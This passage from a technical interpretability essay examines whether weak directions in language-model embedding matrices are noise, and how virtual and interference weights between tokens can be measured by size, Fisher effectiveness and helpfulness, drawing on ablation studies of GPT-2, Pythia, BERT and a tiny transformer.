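The separate eigenvalues are good evidence of structure, but the fit doesn't show that the rest are noise. The curve comes from the Silverstein law, which generalizes Marchenko–Pastur by allowing the true variance to differ between directions. The law takes those variances as input, and Seddik estimated them from the same embedding matrix. GPT-2 has about 65 tokens per dimension, so the measured variances are already close to the true ones, and the law changes them only slightly. A curve built this way would fit almost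 any matrix of this shape, including one in which every direction contained learned structure.

The isotropic noise in Seddik's conclusion would produce a narrower range of eigenvalues. Once the outliers are removed, every remaining eigenvalue should lie between 0.77 and 1.26 times their average, so the largest should be at most 1.64 times the smallest. Differences in vector length would widen this range only a little, to about 0.75 to 1.30 if the standard deviation of squared lengths were half their mean. Seddik does not compare the bulk with this narrower range.

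The same check would be easy for Llama 2, whose singular values Wray found to decline gradually. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of EᵀE. If Llama 2's embedding matrix were isotropic noise, its largest singular value would be about 2.1 times its smallest. A steeper decline would rule out isotropic noise, but it wouldn't show that the weak directions contain information about language, because the optimizer could also make some directions stronger than others.

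Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, claim that the weak directions encode fine-grained meaning, but their proof replaces the variances of these directions with a single noise level. They also trained models using 4-bit numbers and found that the internal representations collapsed into very few directions. Rounding affects the weights, internal states and gradients at once, so the collapse could have causes other than damage to the weak directions.

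### Removing the weak directions

A more direct approach is to delete the weak directions from a trained model and measure how much worse it gets. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) did this in *Small Singular Values Matter* for the matrices inside the layers of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in all matrices of one type and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on a collection of books.

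Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did serious damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, which the attention mechanism uses, removing smaller singular values did steadily less damage. But in the feed-forward matrices, which expand each internal state and then compress it again, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. These matrices also had singular values below the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, so training had apparently made some directions weaker than they would be in a random matrix. Weakening a direction changes how a matrix weighs it against the others, so a small singular value can itself be learned.

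Staats and colleagues also tested BERT on a question-answering task. Removing the smallest singular values before training the model on the task hardly changed its accuracy, but removing them after training reduced it sharply. *SMoA* (2026) cites these removal experiments in arguing that weak directions can't in general be treated as pure noise.

Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, by contrast treats the bulk as noise. Ettori measured the eigenvalues of BERT's internal states, kept only the directions whose eigenvalues were above the Marchenko–Pastur range, and retrained the resulting smaller model to imitate the original. Averaged over three language tasks, this removed 81% of the parameters and raised accuracy by 1.8%.

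The two results are compatible because retraining lets a model move information into the directions that remain. A model can therefore be using the weak directions, as the removals after training show, and still learn to do without them, as it did in Ettori's experiment. Ettori's tasks also only require choosing between a few labels, while predicting the next token may depend on finer distinctions.

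The BERT removals and Ettori's method both left the token embedding matrix unchanged. Whitening provides some indirect evidence, because it strengthens weak directions. In tests by Ono and colleagues, it raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings of word pairs from 0.26 to 0.62, but slightly lowered the correlation for word2vec, from 0.69 to 0.66. Whitening also centres the vectors, so the gain for GPT-2 may come from centring instead.

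The missing experiment is to delete the weakest tenth of the directions from a token matrix, leave its mean in place, and measure the change in prediction error. The control would be to delete random directions with the same total variance. Variance alone can't predict the outcome because, on the output side, a direction's contribution to the differences between token scores is its variance in the matrix multiplied by the square of the internal state's coordinate along it. A direction with a tenth of the usual variance contributes as much as a typical one if that squared coordinate is ten times the usual size. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, so it would need two versions of the experiment, one changing the matrix only for reading and the other only for scoring.

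## Does the model use the association?

An association can pass a significance test and reappear in other models without affecting what any of them computes. Shi and colleagues make the same point about features in general: a feature can have a good description in words even if the network never uses it. They note that showing the network uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring how the output changes.

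The model never multiplies two input embeddings directly, but it does multiply input embeddings by output vectors. Researchers have tested those products by removing them one at a time.

### From reading a token to predicting one

For each position in a text, a language model keeps a running total, a vector that starts as the embedding eᵢ of the token it has just read. Each layer adds its own output to this total. If r is the sum of everything the layers add, the score of token j as the next token is

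(eᵢ + r) · uⱼ = eᵢ · uⱼ + r · uⱼ,

where uⱼ is the output vector of token j. The term eᵢ · uⱼ is the direct effect of reading token i on predicting token j, and it is the same in every text. (Most models also rescale the total before scoring, which multiplies both terms by a factor that varies with the context.)

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced the term virtual weight for connections of this kind. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices on the path between them. The number eᵢ · uⱼ follows from two vectors that training also adjusts for many other pairs, and the model doesn't store it separately.

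In a model with no layers, r would be zero, and the best virtual weights would reproduce how often each token follows any given token. In a full model, the layers predict part of this pattern, and the direct path helps predict the rest, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

These products therefore describe how reading one token affects the scores of possible next tokens, not how similar the tokens are. Suppose the earlier toy model used its three vectors for both input and output. Reading "cup" would then add 9 to the score of "cup", 8 to that of "fork" and 0 to that of "tax". Whenever a tied model's vectors have equal lengths, each token's largest direct effect is on its own score, although words seldom occur twice in a row. In a tied model, the direct effect of "Barack" on the score of "Obama" would also equal that of "Obama" on the score of "Barack". The model's layers have to correct both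 errors.

Even in models with separate matrices, the layers contribute much to predicting one token from another. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for small sets of parameters that could predict the next token from the current one alone. They set the remaining parameters to zero but kept both token matrices intact, so the direct path was always available. The predictions still kept improving until the set included about 10 million parameters outside those matrices, with the largest share in the feed-forward part of the first layer.

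### Interference weights in a toy network

A vocabulary of V tokens has V² virtual weights from input to output, but the two matrices of d-dimensional vectors contain only 2Vd numbers. The model therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and the unavoidable overlap between vectors creates connections between tokens. Researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it arises this way and is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

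*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies unintended connections in the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. The paper treats the table WᵀW as a set of connections from every input feature to every output feature. Only the connection from each feature to itself is intended. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the table has 10,000 entries, of which 9,900 should ideally be zero, but W has only 2,000 numbers. If all 100 vectors had length 1, the root-mean-square size of those 9,900 entries would be at least 0.20, by the Welch bound.

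Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed and compared the two tables. The intended weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the intended weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match.

This supports using replication to tell meaningful associations from random background, but there may be exceptions. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) found counterintuitive interference patterns that two small models shared, and used them to change the behaviour of much larger models in predictable ways.

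Replication was hardly necessary in this network because the intended weights were also the largest. Olah and colleagues had seen intended and unintended weights overlap in size in a real one-layer language model, so they built a harder network to reproduce the problem. It has 128 features in eight groups of 16, and it must compute a random set of connections within the groups using only 16 dimensions. Each possible connection within a group exists with a probability of 10% and has a strength between 0 and 1. About 205 of the 16,384 possible connections among all the features are therefore intended.

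In this network, intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues looked for settings that would produce this overlap but found none that kept all the properties they wanted when training ran to completion. The network therefore illustrates the difficulty but doesn't show how common it is. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

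They also consider two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. Under the other, the whole weight counts as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

Both definitions are expensive to apply to every weight. A model with ten million features has 10¹⁴ pairs of them. Olah and colleagues therefore compared four cheaper scores:

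- the size of the weight
- the weight multiplied by the average activity of its source, counting only moments when its target is active
- the weight multiplied by a similar average in which each moment counts in proportion to the target's activity
- how often the source and target are active together, regardless of the weight

One study counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then measured how well each score identified the real weights. The scores did much better when real weights were counted according to their effect on the loss instead of equally, which suggests that most of the real weights they missed had little effect on the loss.

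In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the harder network. To reproduce its behaviour reliably, they had to keep the compressing matrix fixed at its random starting values. They then used gradient descent to learn a score for each weight, so that the network would have a low loss when only the highest-scoring weights were kept, however many that was. These learned scores identified the real weights far better than the four scores that take little compute. Removing the lowest-scoring weights brought the loss below that of the complete network, which is direct evidence that some of its virtual weights were increasing the loss.

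### Every connection in a small language model

Unlike the toy networks, a language model has no known correct answer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore trained a transformer small enough to measure its connections one by one. It has one layer, a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalization, so every path from one unit to another is a fixed product of matrices.

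A single neuron in the feed-forward part of the layer often responds to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a wider network that approximates this part using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. They added the transcoder's error back separately, so the expanded model gives the same output as the original.

The expansion has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. The counts below are calculated from the model's dimensions. The 5,120 inputs include positions in the text, and paths through attention are counted separately for each of the model's four attention heads.

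| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| from a token or position directly to an output score | 21.0 million |
| from a token or position through attention to an output score | 83.9 million |
| from a token or position directly to a feature | 21.0 million |
| from a token or position through attention to a feature | 83.9 million |
| from a feature to an output score | 16.8 million |
| between two tokens or positions, setting how much one attends to the other | 104.9 million |

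One of the model's correct predictions shows why these weights are hard to interpret. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the model predicts "E", although none of the three main paths to the output ranks "E" first. The top-ranked token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the feed-forward part. The model predicts "E" because it scores fairly well on all three.

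The direct path combines the effects of the current token and its position. For the token "IN" alone, the largest virtual weight goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's output (its effectiveness) and how much it improves the predictions (its helpfulness).

To find the effectiveness, let aₖ be the amount that a weight adds to the score of token k in some context, and let pₖ be the probability the model gives that token. Removing the weight changes each pₖ to pₖe^(−aₖ), up to a common rescaling. The usual measure of the difference between two such sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small changes, it is about half the variance of a, with each token weighted by its probability. Averaging over a large body of text gives

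effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The matrix behind this variance is the Fisher information, so Turner and colleagues call the measure Fisher effectiveness.

For a virtual weight w from token i to the score of token j, a equals w for token j and zero for every other token. The formula becomes

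effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is 1 at positions where i is the current token and 0 elsewhere. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the model already considers its target very unlikely. Suppose token i is the current token at one position in a thousand. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 2 × 10⁻⁹. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times as high.

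Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss, in nats, when the weight is removed. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Calculating helpfulness for a direct weight takes three steps.

1. Removing w multiplies token j's term in the softmax by e^(−w). The sum of all the terms shrinks by a factor of 1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−w)).
2. If j is not the next token, the loss changes by the logarithm of that factor. For a positive w this is below zero, so removing the weight improves the prediction.
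3. If j is the next token, its own score also falls by w, so the loss changes by the same logarithm plus w.

A positive weight to a token that never comes next, such as the weight from "IN" to "utions", is therefore always at least slightly harmful.

The formula also shows what makes a weight harmful in general. Let q be the share of cases in which j really follows i, and p̄ the average probability that the model gives it. For small weights, the average change in loss at positions where i is the current token is approximately

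w(q − p̄) + ½ w² E[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

The last term is the weight's effectiveness, measured only over these positions. It is never negative, so a positive weight can be harmful only if the model overestimates how often j follows i. If training could set each virtual weight separately, it would adjust w until q equaled p̄ on the training text, and no direct weight would be harmful there.

Harmful direct weights must then arise because pairs share vectors or because training stopped too soon. Turner and colleagues attribute the "utions" weight to sharing. But the model's loss was still falling when training ended, so more training might have corrected some of its other harmful weights.

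### Why size is a poor guide

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large because one of the 4,096 weights from "IN" has to be the largest. Turner and colleagues found that these weights roughly follow a normal curve and that their median size is about a third of the maximum. In a random sample of this size from a normal curve centred on zero, the median size would typically be less than a fifth of the maximum. The largest weight is therefore smaller relative to the median than expected by chance, so "utions" is not an outlier and a test for unusually large values would probably not detect it.

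The effectiveness of the same weights varies by ten orders of magnitude. The weight to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top tokens were plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

An important connection can also have a small weight. One feature in the model responds mainly to line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, while the weight from the newline token is one of many weak positive ones. The strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens.

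Turner and colleagues found that attention gives the feature positive input when the surrounding text contains code such as "public" or ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but negative direct weights cancel much of it for the other whitespace tokens. The small newline weight matters because the input to newlines isn't canceled in this way. The large position weights have almost no effect because their direct input and their input through attention nearly cancel.

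But a weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the opening bytes of Chinese characters. The strongest negative weights go to tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Size alone therefore doesn't show whether a large weight is essential or useless.

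Effectiveness is a better guide, but it doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. Another feature responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but other harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

To see whether this holds across the model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights over the full range of effectiveness and measured the helpfulness of each on a billion tokens of text. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

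### How many connections does the model need?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a short, readable list of connections. Turner and colleagues removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The last column gives the corresponding drop in the geometric mean probability of the correct token, calculated from the loss.

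| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Drop in probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 6.8% |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38. Removing 85% of the virtual weights therefore undoes about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did far more damage at every stage. But even removing the least effective weights made predictions much worse once only 1% of the weights remained, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

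The 15% of connections that remain after the last step in the table still number about 50 million. To see whether a better score could shorten the list, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. They found that 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect.

The 47.6% is weak evidence that all these weights are useful. If the remaining weights had no true effect, measurement noise would still give about half of them, or 44% of the total, a positive measured effect. However, tens of percent of the sample still counted as helpful when Turner and colleagues required a 95% confidence interval above zero.

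The helpful effects are also very unequal. The most helpful 2.43% of the sampled weights account for 90% of all positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the whole model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. The 2.43% is only about 190 weights in the sample, so the percentage could be noticeably different in another sample. Turner and colleagues did not build a model from these weights alone, because finding them all would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight.

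In the sample, total positive helpfulness is about 13 times total negative helpfulness. Scaled up to the whole model, the harmful weights would raise the loss by about 0.5 nats if their effects added up. That would be a substantial increase from sharing vectors, but separate effects do not have to add up.

### What removing one weight can miss

In the position weights of the line-break feature, the direct and attention inputs nearly cancel, so removing either one alone would disturb the feature, while removing both would change little. A test that removes one weight at a time would therefore make both look important. Arora and colleagues criticize single-weight removal for this reason, and compare methods by the loss that results when many weights are missing at once.

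The opposite error occurs when two paths support the same prediction. If a model can predict "Obama" after "Barack" through the direct path and through its first layer, removing either one may hardly affect the prediction. Chang and Bergen describe such a component as sufficient but not necessary. Removal tests only necessity, so a researcher has to test sufficiency by adding the component to a much simpler model and checking whether the behaviour appears.

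Removal experiments also need a control, because deleting any parameters at all might damage a model. When Chang and Bergen deleted their small set of parameters from the complete models, predictions became far worse. Deleting a random set of the same size, distributed over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

Turner and colleagues studied only one model, trained on about 98 million tokens of text, far less than commercial models use, so their results may not hold for larger models. Researchers can delete a virtual weight only in the expanded version of the model, because no single parameter of the original corresponds to it. The counts also depend on the units chosen. If the model handles tokens in groups, such as those that end words, a few connections between groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better units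 would simplify the model more than using a better score would.

Computation is less of an obstacle for the direct connections between tokens than for the rest. The average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) doesn't involve the weight, so it can be computed for every pair in one pass over a text. Llama 2 has about a billion such pairs, which is manageable. Its normalization step rescales the direct effect in each context, but s could include that factor if the calculation treats it as fixed. Connections between features inside a large model are far more numerous and harder to measure.

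### Back to similarity within one dictionary

None of these results directly shows whether a model uses the similarity between two input embeddings, such as those of "queen" and "prince", but the similarity does affect their virtual weights. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.2, the embedding of "queen" is 0.2 times that of "prince" plus a much longer vector at right angles to it. Suppose reading "prince" adds 2 to the score of "Charles". The component along "prince" then adds 0.4 to the score of "Charles" after "queen", but the effect of the longer vector can easily cancel or exceed this. Similar embeddings therefore tend to have similar direct effects, but a cosine of 0.2 guarantees very little about any particular prediction.

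Training seems to produce some of this similarity because it is useful for prediction. *Context Staircase* (2026) tracked a language model's token embeddings during training and compared them with the tokens that followed each one in the text. At first, two tokens had similar embeddings mainly if similar tokens followed them, and other patterns developed later. This result explains where part of the similarity comes from, but it doesn't show that the finished model still depends on it.

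A researcher could test this by subtracting the "prince" component from the embedding of "queen" to remove their overlap, restoring the vector's length, and measuring the loss on text that contains "queen". As a control, the researcher could rotate the embedding by the same angle in random directions. In a tied model, the change should apply only when the model reads the token, so that it doesn't directly change the output scores. A rise in the loss still might not be specific to this pair, because subtracting "prince" would also make "queen" less similar to "king", "princess" and every other word close to "prince".
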